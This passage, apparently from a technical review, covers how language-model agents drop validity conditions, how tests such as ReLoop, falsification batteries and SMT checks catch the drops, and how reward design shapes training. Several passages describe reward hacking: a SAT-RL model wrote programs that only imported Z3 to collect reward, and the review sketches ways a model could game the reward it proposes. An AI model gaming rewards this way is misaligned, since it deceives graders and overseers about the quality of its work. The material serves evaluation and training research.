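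x + y ≤ 10, x ≥ 2 and x ≤ 6.

The best plan is 6 jugs and 4 bowls, for £46. If the program omits the limit on handles, the solver fills the kiln with jugs and reports £50. The table shows what happens when a tester changes the number of handles:

| Program | Original number | Half as many | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 6 handles | £46 | £43 | no possible plan |
| Limit missing | £50 | £50 | £50 |
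| Correct, 30 handles | £50 | £50 | no possible plan |

Halving the 6 handles lowers the correct program's result by 6.5% and leaves the faulty program's result unchanged, so a test that expects a change of at least 5% would find the error. But if the potter has 30 handles, the kiln is the limit. Halving the handles to 15 then doesn't change the correct program's result, and the same test would wrongly report an error.

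ReLoop, the system of Lian and colleagues, uses a 5% threshold with much larger changes. A language model lists the limits and costs in the problem description, and the software changes each one in turn. It multiplies a capacity by 0.001 and a demand by 100, for example. It then compares the new optimum z' with the original z:

r = |z' - z| / |z|.

If r is below 5%, ReLoop warns that the constraint or cost is probably missing, and a model tries to repair the program. Between 5% and 30%, ReLoop records the result but takes no action. It passes the program if the change is larger or if the problem no longer has a solution. ReLoop would therefore pass the potter example with 30 handles, because 0.03 of a handle isn't enough to fill the order for 2 jugs.

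Even such a large change can leave a correct optimum unchanged. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* gives the example of a bakery chain that must choose which of three depots to open. The cheapest plan leaves the Aston depot closed, so cutting Aston's capacity to a thousandth of its original value doesn't change the optimum, and the threshold test flags a correct model. The paper proves that no threshold solves this, because any threshold above zero flags some correct models and a threshold of zero never flags anything.

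ReLoop's protection against bad repairs has a similar weakness. According to Lian and colleagues, the software undoes a repair if the optimum moves by more than 4%. Restoring the limit of 6 handles would lower the potter's optimum from £50 to £46, a change of 8%, so ReLoop would undo a correct repair.

### Tests that a correct model must pass

A better test is to set the number of handles to zero, as in the last column of the potter's table. The potter then can't make the 2 jugs the customer ordered, so every correct program must report that no plan is possible. A program that still reports £50 has left out the limit on handles. This test needs no threshold, and it works whether the potter started with 6 handles or 30.

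Setting the limit to 0 makes the problem impossible because of the order for 2 jugs. Without that order, the potter could make only bowls, and a correct program would return a plan. The tester must therefore first check that a limit of 0 makes the problem impossible.

*Falsification-Based Verification* builds a battery of such tests from established results in optimisation theory. The tester first records what each number in the problem description stands for, such as a capacity, a requirement or a cost. Some of the tests are:

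| Change | What a correct model must do |
|---|---|
| Raise a capacity | return an equally good or better result |
| Set a capacity to 0, if that makes the problem impossible | report that there is no solution |
| Make one activity extremely expensive | return the same result as a model without that activity |
| Set all requirements to 0 in a problem that has only costs | return a cost of 0 |
| Swap all the numbers for two interchangeable items | return the same result |

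The researchers ran the battery on 326 correct models from NL4OPT, a collection of word problems with reference formulations. It flagged none of them, while their version of ReLoop's threshold test flagged 54.9%. They then planted errors, and the battery detected 56.1% of the 3,361 core ones, which included reversed inequalities, swapped limits, missing cost terms and omitted constraints.

The results for omitted constraints, the clearest case of a lost condition, depend heavily on what the tester knows:

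| Test | Omitted constraints detected | Correct models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Battery, with a reference formulation | 42.9% | 0.0% |
| Battery, without one | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Threshold test | 86.8% | 54.9% |

The test suits benchmarks because they have a reference, which lets the tester confirm that setting the limit to 0 makes the true problem impossible. In the 270 cases where it did, the battery caught every omission. Without a reference, the tester has only the agent's program, which doesn't contain the missing limit, so there is nothing to set to 0. An agent helping a real user would first need a separate list of the user's constraints, and the test would be only as complete as that list.

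Avoiding false alarms also depends on labelling each number correctly. When a language model did the labelling, the battery flagged 155 NL4OPT programs whose answers matched the reference. The researchers reviewed all 155 and found that 5 had the kind of error the test reported, 31 had some other fault, and 119 were correct but had been flagged because of labelling mistakes. Skipping tests where a number's label conflicted with its position in the program cut the 155 flags to 13, but the battery then found fewer real errors.

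Some errors are invisible to the battery however well the tester labels the numbers, and the paper proves this for several kinds:

- **A rescaled objective.** If the program counts profit in pence instead of pounds, no test of this kind can tell. This is harmless because the best plan stays the same.
- **A constraint that never matters at the tested values.** If an extra rule makes no difference in any of the tests, the battery can't find it, though the rule may matter for other inputs.
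- **One number at the wrong scale.** If the program doubles the number of handles by mistake, raising the number still never reduces profit, and setting it to 0 still makes the order impossible. Only swapping two interchangeable items can reveal the error. The battery found 38.8% of errors in which one number was ten times too large.

Profit problems also allow fewer tests than cost problems. Making an activity extremely expensive is equivalent to removing it, but setting its profit to 0 is not, because a product that earns nothing may still be needed before the business can make something else.

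A strong language model caught more faults than the battery but also flagged some correct models. On a set of 132 faulty and 60 correct models, a majority vote over five answers from DeepSeek-V4-flash found 93.2% of the faults and flagged 11.7% of the correct models. The battery found 47.7% of the faults and flagged no correct models. Most of the language model's false flags were for allowing fractions where the reference also allowed them. A sensible order is to run the battery first and treat its flags as firm, then ask a language model to look for other faults and have a person review the ones it reports.

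### Comparing the written model with the program

Models often write out the mathematics before the program, so a tester can compare the two. *ORSMT* does this with an SMT solver, in both directions, as with equations. The solver searches for a plan that the written model allows and the program forbids, then for the reverse. If the potter's written model includes the limit of 6 handles and the program doesn't, the solver might return 7 jugs and 3 bowls. If it proves that neither kind of plan exists, the two versions allow the same plans. A further query tests whether they rank those plans in the same order.

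The comparison is exact for linear constraints and usually fast. With a ten-second limit, the software reached a decision on 94.6% of 3,034 problems, but on only 4 of the 14 with at least 1,000 constraints.

A test based on answers can miss a reversed condition. In one problem, the goal is to choose how many boats, planes, trains and trucks to make from limited wood and steel. A Qwen2.5 model wrote that there must be at least as many planes as boats, but its program required at least as many boats as planes. The best plan was to make 89 trains and nothing else, so the reversed rule did not change the answer. The program returned 623, which matched the reference, and ReLoop marked it as verified. The SMT solver found that the program wrongly forbids making one plane and no boats.

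Across six sizes of Qwen2.5, an old model family, the SMT solver found 1,905 outputs in which the written model and the program disagreed. ReLoop's first stage, which checks only that a program runs and returns a solution, passed 1,716 of them. Its second stage, which changes the limits and costs, reached a decision on only 375 of the outputs and flagged 324. It also flagged 369 outputs in which the written model and the program matched. Some of those flags may have been right, since both can omit the same constraint.

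*ORSMT* also measured how often an error leaves the best value unchanged. The researchers deleted constraints from optimisation models and kept the 2,619 cases where the deletion provably changed the set of allowed plans. Comparing the best values missed 53.5% of these deletions, and 63.6% of the changes when a whole-number requirement was removed instead. Their models and edits may not be typical of agents' mistakes, but a benchmark that scores only the final value could easily overlook half of the lost constraints.

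The two versions can agree and both be wrong. In another problem, a travel company had to choose how many of four tour packages to run while meeting two minimum standards for quality. Both the written model and the program left out the standards, and the solver's answer was to run no tours, at a cost of 0. With the standards restored, the lowest cost was 16,300. To find an omission that both versions share, the tester also needs a formal statement of the user's requirements.

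The researchers had such requirements for 654 outputs, mostly because the benchmarks supplied reference formulations. They proved that 293 outputs met every requirement and that 54 broke a requirement taken from the problem. Another 75 broke only symmetry-breaking rules, and the software could not determine whether the remaining 232 met the requirements.

### A proposed paired test for agents

These methods test equations and encodings, but none tracks whether a condition in a tool's output reaches the user. The test proposed here would do that, though no published study appears to have run it.

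Each item would come in two versions with the same request and the same tool output. The only difference would be whether the exceptional case falls inside the range that the user cares about:

| | Exception inside the range | Exception outside the range |
|---|---|---|
| Request | simplify (x^2 - 1)/(x - 1) for x from 0 to 3 | simplify (x^2 - 1)/(x - 1) for x from 2 to 10 |
| Tool output | x + 1 | x + 1 |
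| Good answer | x + 1, except that the original is undefined at x = 1 | x + 1 |
| Error to look for | the answer leaves out the exception | the answer adds an exception the user doesn't need |

Some items should have a whole range of exceptions. For the break-even formula, the user could say that each unit costs £8 to make and that the price will be between £6 and £12. In the other version, the price would be between £9 and £12. The formula is the same in both, but only the first user needs to be told that a price of £8 or less will never cover the fixed costs.

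The test would give three scores:

- **Correctness:** whether the formula or number is right for ordinary values in the user's range.
- **Stated conditions:** whether the answer deals with every exceptional case inside the range.
- **Needless caveats:** whether the answer mentions exceptions that can't arise for this user.

An agent would pass a pair only if it got both versions right. An agent that always or never mentions conditions would therefore fail every pair. The three scores should also appear separately, because a needless condition wastes a few seconds of the user's time, while a missing one can lead to a wrong decision.

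The tester should replay a stored tool result instead of running the tool each time, so that both versions receive the same output. The tester should also record every call and the model's visible working, which would help show whether the agent missed the condition or noticed it and left it out. Two more versions would help find the cause. In one, the agent has no tool and does the algebra itself. If it still loses as many conditions, delegation isn't the problem. In the other, the tool returns the condition along with the result, which would show how much a better wrapper could help.

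Scoring the stated conditions needs some care because the same condition can be worded in different ways, such as "x ≠ 1", "x can be anything but 1" and "there is a gap at 1". A language model could turn each statement into a formula, and a program could then check whether the formula excludes the right values within the user's range. Checking validity with exact arithmetic rather than a language model seems wise, given how often the models in *Beyond the Answer Key* rejected valid but unusual working.

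The test would also need many different problems. With 400 unrelated pairs and a pass rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points. If the tester instead writes 40 problems and makes ten copies of each with new numbers, results within each group of ten will probably be correlated. If that correlation is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 0.3 × 9 = 3.7, and the margin of error grows to about 9 points.

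A passing score would cover only the kinds of condition in the test. Users also rarely state their range as clearly as in the test. When the range is vague, a short caveat is often the right choice, so any pair in which a caveat counts as an error should have an unambiguous range.

### Conditions missing from the test questions

The person or model that writes a test question can lose a condition too. Suppose a textbook chapter begins with the assumption that all variables are positive and includes an exercise to simplify √(x^2), with x as the expected answer. If someone copies the exercise into a benchmark without that assumption, an agent that correctly answers |x| will be marked wrong.

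Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) run MathArena, a platform that regularly creates new test questions from recent mathematics papers. Their paper, *Beyond Benchmarks*, describes a filter for questions with missing conditions. At first, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the questions from the papers' abstracts. This makes omissions likely, since an author may summarise a formula in the abstract and leave a condition such as "n is odd" to the theorem itself. Automated checks then tested, among other things, whether each question included all the assumptions it needed, before people reviewed the questions for correctness.

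Since August 2026, the model that writes the questions has worked from the full text of each paper. It is told to include in each question every definition and assumption that a solver would need without the paper. An automated step then compares the question with the supporting passages and checks that it is self-contained, and a person makes any corrections. Each edition costs about $100 in model calls and takes a day of human review, so this kind of checking is affordable even for a small benchmark.

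Another MathArena test, BrokenArXiv, asks a model to try to prove a claim that a recent paper shows to be false. The model can use Python and SageMath but not the internet. The grader records whether the model claims a proof, changes the statement, admits a limitation or rejects the claim. On the August questions, GPT-6.1 Sol never claimed to have proved a false statement. This is encouraging, but a research claim that is completely false may be easier to distrust than a familiar formula with one missing exception. A tester could adapt the format by deleting one condition from a true theorem and giving credit to models that restore it.

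The proposed paired test would need a filter like MathArena's because the scoring depends on the range stated in each question. If the phrase "for x from 2 to 10" were missing from a question, an agent that mentioned x = 1 would be right, but the grader would count it as a needless caveat. A program can prevent this by reading the range from the final wording of each question, recalculating the exceptional cases and checking that each falls inside or outside the range as intended.

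## Training models to keep conditions

A model trained on questions that omit a condition may learn to leave such conditions out, while the same omission in a test question may make a careful model lose a mark.

Developers mostly use three kinds of training. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to imitate example responses. In *preference optimisation*, it learns from pairs of responses to favour the better one. In *reinforcement learning*, it attempts tasks, and training makes higher-reward attempts more likely.

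### What a reward for the final answer teaches

Many reinforcement learning methods have the model attempt each task several times and compare the attempts. The *advantage* of an attempt with reward R is

(R - mean reward)/(standard deviation of the rewards).

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the task is to simplify (x^2 - 1)/(x - 1) and the answer key is x + 1. In eight attempts, the model answers "x + 1" four times and "x + 1, for x ≠ 1" four times. A grader that requires an exact match scores the first answer 1 and the second 0. The mean and standard deviation of the eight scores are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and -1, and training makes the model less likely to state the condition.

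A more lenient grader gives all eight attempts a reward of 1. Each attempt's advantage is then 0/0, so developers add a small constant to the denominator or discard the task. Either way, the task doesn't train the model to keep the condition.

Published training methods include both kinds of grader. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the subject, gives sample code that awards the correctness mark only if the boxed text matches the key exactly. The model could write the condition outside the box without losing the mark, but it would get no reward for doing so. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) criticises such rules because they give zero to valid answers written in a different form. The grader in *VERIFY-RL* (2026) uses the same kind of SymPy check as the SageMath study, so it would also accept an answer that drops x ≠ 1.

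Some evidence suggests that rewarding accuracy alone leads models to explain less. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) describes a model for teaching science and mathematics that, under such a reward, often gave the correct answer without enough explanation for a student. The paper doesn't discuss validity conditions, but a model could easily drop them in the same way.

Training on optimisation problems can also reward encodings that drop a condition. *Learning to Model Optimization Problems from Solver Outcomes* (2026) and *PEARL* (2026) both base the main reward on whether the solver's result matches a reference. For the school trip with 130 pupils, an encoding without the coach limit would earn the full main reward, because the limit doesn't change the lowest cost.

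A final-answer reward does help when losing the condition changes the answer. If the task is to solve (x^2 - 1)/(x - 1) = 2, the correct answer is "no solution", and a model that answers x = 1 gets no reward. So the choice of training problems matters as well as the grader. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found that standard reinforcement learning could reduce how often models declined unanswerable problems by more than 80%. When 10% of the training problems were unanswerable because information was missing or ambiguous, the models largely regained the ability to decline such problems and lost little accuracy on solvable ones.

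### Training an agent to choose statistical tests

Fisher-R1 is the closest example of training an agent to respect assumptions. Miao and colleagues trained it to do well on tasks like those in P-Bench, starting from the 7-billion- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, an old open model.

The training tasks are synthetic. For each of 27 statistical methods, Claude Sonnet 4.6 drafted a program that simulates suitable data and applies the method. The result becomes the answer key. One task asks whether two groups of servers respond equally fast. The response times are heavily skewed, so the key uses a rank-based test, which gives p = 0.018. A t-test gives p = 0.071 and leads to the opposite decision. Some prompts mention a feature such as the skew, while others leave the agent to notice it. Only 60 of the 8,642 tasks have a planted data problem, either missing values or extreme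 ones.

Training began with supervised fine-tuning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked through a sample of the tasks in five fixed steps, including checking the assumptions of the method it was considering. Miao and colleagues kept the 3,851 analyses that agreed well enough with the answer key and trained the smaller model to imitate them.

Reinforcement learning followed. A response in the required format earns

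R = 0.9 × exp(-|z - z*|) + 0.1 × d,

where z and z* are the z-scores for the reported p-value and the key's p-value, each capped at 5. The value of d is 1 if the agent's decision matches the key and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose the key has p = 0.20, but the agent ignores clustering and reports p = 0.01. The z-scores are 1.282 and 2.576, which differ by 1.294. Since exp(-1.294) is about 0.274 and the decision is wrong, the reward is 0.9 × 0.274, or about 0.25. In the server task, the t-test would earn about 0.52 despite leading to the wrong decision. The rank-based test would earn 1, so training would still favour it if the model tried both.

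Miao and colleagues' prompt tells the agent to include the results of its assumption checks in the final answer, but their reward doesn't score those results. An agent that picks the right test without checking anything gets the same reward as one that checks carefully. The reward also doesn't score the choice of method, because the researchers expected that an unsuitable method would usually produce a different p-value.

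The 7B model's Strict score, which requires the right decision and a similar p-value, rose from 13.2% to 30.6% on the hard tasks. That is level with GPT-5.4. Both stages of training contributed:

| Training of the 7B model | Easy, Strict | Hard, Strict |
|---|---|---|
| none | 36.3% | 13.2% |
| supervised fine-tuning only | 30.2% | 14.3% |
| reinforcement learning only | 44.4% | 25.2% |
| both | 65.7% | 30.6% |

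Imitating analyses that included an assumption check did little by itself, but it made the reinforcement learning much more effective.

Miao and colleagues also compared one run of the 7B model on every task before and after training:

| Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Passed Strict | 124 of 425 | 212 of 425 |
| Operational failure | 185 | 36 |
| Wrong choice of method | 50 | 29 |
| Passed Strict, no planted problem | 33.8% | 57.2% |
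| Passed Strict, planted problem | 12.1% | 23.1% |

The largest gain came from fewer operational failures, so much of what the model learned was how to finish an analysis. It also seems to have become better at choosing a method. Among runs without an operational failure, the share that used a wrong method fell from about 21% (50 of 240) to 7% (29 of 389). On tasks that called for Spearman's test, successes rose from 7 to 42 out of 55.

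The trained model still failed more than three quarters of the tasks with planted problems. A likely reason is that only 60 training tasks, fewer than 1%, had such a problem, and none of them involved unequal variance or clustering, which P-Bench also includes. The study doesn't report whether the agent checked assumptions more often after training.

### Rewarding a better argument for the same answer

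Fatahi Bayat and colleagues used preference optimisation to counter tool-induced myopia, in which a model replaces an argument with calculations. They trained one model, GPT-4.1, on pairs of solutions with the same intermediate and final results. Since the solutions in each pair were equally correct, the model could learn only from differences in their reasoning.

To create the preferred solutions, they added a sentence to the prompt telling GPT-4.1 to treat code and its results "only as helpful hints" and to derive the solution mathematically. For the rejected ones, GPT-4.1 rewrote parts of these solutions to skip some of the reasoning and rely on the code's output. They also tested the one-sentence prompt without any training:

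| GPT-4.1 | Correct answers | Missing reference steps | Preferred to the untrained model with the interpreter | Step-checking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| without the interpreter | 24.6% | 48.1% | 54.4% | 88.6% |
| with the interpreter | 27.0% | 49.9% | | 85.9% |
| with the interpreter and the prompt | 25.1% | 49.4% | 52.7% | 82.9% |
| with the interpreter, after training | 27.6% | 46.6% | 58.2% | 83.3% |

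Accuracy was 0.6 percentage points higher after training, a difference of six problems out of 1,000 that could easily be chance. The trained model left out fewer reference steps and the judge preferred its solutions, but its step-checking score fell. The prompt led to smaller improvements in omitted steps and judge preference, and it lowered accuracy by about two points.

The researchers' instructions for making the rejected solutions suggested phrases such as "the computation suggests", so GPT-4.1 could have learned to avoid those phrases without arguing more completely. The judge, GPT-5, might also have favoured solutions that didn't contain them.

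A developer could build similar pairs for validity conditions, with "x + 1, except at x = 1" preferred to "x + 1". Both answers contain the same formula, so the model would have to learn from the condition. The training set would also need pairs where "x + 1" is preferred because the user's range excludes x = 1. Otherwise, the model would probably learn to add a condition every time.

### Training models to reject false results

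Yang and colleagues tried to train three open models to stop repeating false search results. For supervised fine-tuning, they used 194 successful runs with correct search results and 64 in which Qwen3-30B had resisted a false one. For preference optimisation, they used 327 pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair began with the same false result, and the one that resisted it was marked as preferred. For reinforcement learning, they used 452 questions, each given once with correct results and once with false ones, and rewarded only a correct final answer.

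They then tested the models on 418 other questions. The table shows how often each model adopted a false result:

| Training | Qwen3-30B | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 83.1% | 68.8% | 67.2% |
| supervised fine-tuning | 78.6% | 78.6% | 71.6% |
| preference optimisation | 78.4% | 67.4% | 66.1% |
| reinforcement learning | 80.6% | 71.3% | 68.1% |

Preference optimisation reduced adoption in all three models, but by at most 4.7 percentage points. Reinforcement learning increased it in two of the three. All of these changes except the 4.7-point reduction were small enough to be chance. Supervised fine-tuning also made the models less accurate when the search results were correct, with GPT-OSS-20B falling from 94.5% to 85.6%.

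The reward may explain why reinforcement learning helped so little, though the study didn't test this. In half of the training prompts, the search results were correct, so trusting them earned the reward. In the other half, if the model repeated the false answer in all four attempts at a question, every attempt scored 0 and it learned nothing. A model that warned of conflicting evidence but settled on the wrong answer also scored the same as one that repeated the false result without comment.

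Both the training and the tests used web search, so the results don't show whether the same methods would help with false numbers from a code interpreter, let alone with lost conditions.

Yang and colleagues used the code interpreter to test *activation steering*, which changes the numbers a model computes internally (its activations) as it writes. They first trained a simple classifier on the activations, using only runs in which the model had accepted the tool's result. In all three models, the classifier separated correct results from false ones almost perfectly. The activations may therefore have contained some information about the problem even when the model repeated a false result. But many of the false results had the wrong sign or were far too large, so the classifier may have detected only that they looked implausible.

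The researchers then took the average difference in the model's activations between false and correct results and added it to the activations as the model continued writing. Adding a small amount reduced how often Qwen3-30B adopted false numbers from 58% to 45%. It also raised the model's accuracy from 23% to 29% when the tool output was false, without lowering accuracy when the output was correct. Adding four times as much cut adoption to 3%, but the model then solved only 10% of problems even when the tool output was correct. In Gemma-4-31B, the small amount reduced adoption by 3 percentage points but also lowered accuracy with false tool output by 10 points.

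This kind of steering probably wouldn't recover a lost condition. It makes a model react as if the tool had returned a false number, but 1 is the correct solution to x + 1 = 2.

### Why training helped more in one study

Fisher-R1 improved far more than the models in the other two studies. No experiment has isolated the reasons, so what follows is inference.

The models' starting point probably matters most. The 7B model had operational failures on 44% of the P-Bench tasks, so it had a lot of room to improve in basic skills. The models that Yang and colleagues trained already answered more than 90% of questions correctly when the search results were right, so they had little left to learn except how to resist false results.

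Fisher-R1 also had much more training data, with thousands of analyses and synthetic tasks. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues had about 600 problems to make pairs from, and Yang and colleagues had a few hundred examples for each method. The Fisher-R1 reward is also higher for better wrong answers than for worse ones, so the model can learn from a task even if every attempt fails.

The tasks also differ in whether the agent can find the mistake. An agent with a data file can plot it and see the outliers, but one whose search results all contain the same false fact may have no way to discover the truth. An agent can usually detect a lost condition, because it still has the user's original equation and can check the answer against it. This is reason for some optimism about training, as long as the reward depends on the check.

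### Rewarding the encoding

Sun and Meel (2026), in *SAT-RL*, rewarded the encoding as well as the answer. They trained the 4-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5 on logic puzzles made from formulas, with each part of a formula turned into a sentence. The model writes a program for a symbolic solver and says whether all the conditions can hold together. Its total reward is the sum of four parts:

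| Part | Reward |
|---|---|
| The answer is in the required format | 0.1 |
| The answer is correct | 1, or 0 for "I don't know", or slightly less than -1 if wrong |
| The last program runs and uses the assigned solver | 0.1 |
| The encoding is equivalent to the original formula | 1 |

The penalty for a wrong answer makes a random guess between yes and no score slightly below 0 on average for correctness, so a model that can't determine the answer does better to report that.

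As in *ORSMT*, Z3 checks equivalence by searching for a case that satisfies the encoding but not the original formula, or the reverse.

Would this reward notice a missing constraint? One of the paper's examples is a puzzle about whether three scientists' experiments succeed. Write A, B and C for success by Anna, Ben and Clara. The conditions are:

1. C or not A
2. C or not B
3. not C or not B
4. C or B

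Conditions 2 and 4 together mean that Clara must succeed, whatever happens to Ben, so condition 1 must also be true. The model left condition 1 out of its program and still earned the full reward of 2.2, which is reasonable because the omission changed nothing.

Suppose the model had left out condition 3 instead. The remaining conditions can still all be true at once, so the answer would still be "yes", and a reward based only on the final answer would not reflect the error. But the program would allow Ben to succeed, which the puzzle forbids. Z3 would find that case, and the reward would drop to 1.2. The check detects a missing constraint whenever leaving it out changes which solutions are allowed, even if the final answer stays the same.

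The equivalence reward raised the 9B model's accuracy on the test puzzles from 91.2% to 97.2%, and the share of its encodings that were equivalent to the original from 80.6% to 94.0%. The model also exploited the reward for running by writing programs that only imported Z3 and printed a message. These programs encoded nothing but still earned 0.1.

This method needs a reference formula and a list matching the formula's variables to the things in the puzzle, and neither is available when training on ordinary user requests. Because the puzzles state every condition, the training teaches a model to translate stated conditions faithfully but not to supply ones the user left out.

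*VeriLogic* (2026) similarly adds a reward when a program verifies the model's proof that a claim is true or false. A model can earn credit for a correct verdict of "unknown", but not the extra reward for a proof. The correct verdict would be "unknown" for a claim that holds only under a condition the premises don't settle, so the extra reward wouldn't help a model learn to identify the missing condition.

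### A possible reward for stating conditions

The paired test proposed earlier could also serve as training, since each question gives a range and a program can work out which exceptional cases lie inside it. One possible reward, which no published study appears to have tested, is

R = c × (0.5 + 0.5s - 0.25m).

Here c is 1 if the formula is right for ordinary values and 0 if it is wrong. The value of s is the share of exceptional cases inside the user's range that the answer states, or 1 if there are none. The value of m is the number of needless conditions, counted up to a maximum of 2. If the request is to simplify (x^2 - 1)/(x - 1), the rewards are:

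| Answer | For x from 0 to 3 | For x from 2 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| x + 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| x + 1, except at x = 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| x + 1, except at x = 1 and x = -1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| x - 1, except at x = 1 | 0 | 0 |

The score deducts twice as much for a missing condition as for a needless one because a missing condition is the more serious error. Over the pair, a model that never mentions x = 1 averages 0.75, one that always mentions it averages 0.875, and one that uses the range correctly scores 1. Multiplying by c gives a wrong formula a score of zero, even if the conditions attached to it are good.

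The reward can reinforce stating the condition only if the model does so in at least some attempts, so a developer would probably need to start with supervised examples. Both Fisher-R1 and SAT-RL did much worse without a supervised stage, and the 9B model in SAT-RL fell to 54.9%, about the level of guessing.

A model could game this reward, for example by writing "x + 1, wherever the original expression is defined", which is true but leaves the user to find the exception. If a language model converts the stated conditions into formulas for the grader, that converter might work out x ≠ 1 itself and give the answer credit for a condition it didn't state. The developer can prevent this by showing the converter only the answer, not the question.

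The model could also exclude too many values. "x + 1, if x is not a whole number" correctly rules out x = 1, but also values such as 0, 2 and 3, where the formula is valid. A grader that checks only whether the answer excludes x = 1 would give it full marks. The grader should compare all the excluded values with the true exceptions and count any extra ones as needless conditions.

If the grader reads the whole response, the model could also pass by mentioning x = 1 in its working while giving the user only x + 1. The grader should therefore read only the text that the user will see. Rewarding longer explanations would be a poor substitute. *Aryabhata 2* includes answer length in its reward to encourage fuller explanations, but a model could increase that part of the reward by padding its answer.

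The model might learn a shortcut from the training questions, such as adding "x ≠ 1" whenever the range starts at 0. Varying the formulas, exceptions and wording would make such shortcuts harder to learn. The developer could also leave one kind of condition out of training and test the model on it. If a model trained on fractions learns to exclude zero denominators but still accepts the logarithm of a negative number, it has probably learned a rule about fractions rather than a general habit of checking conditions.
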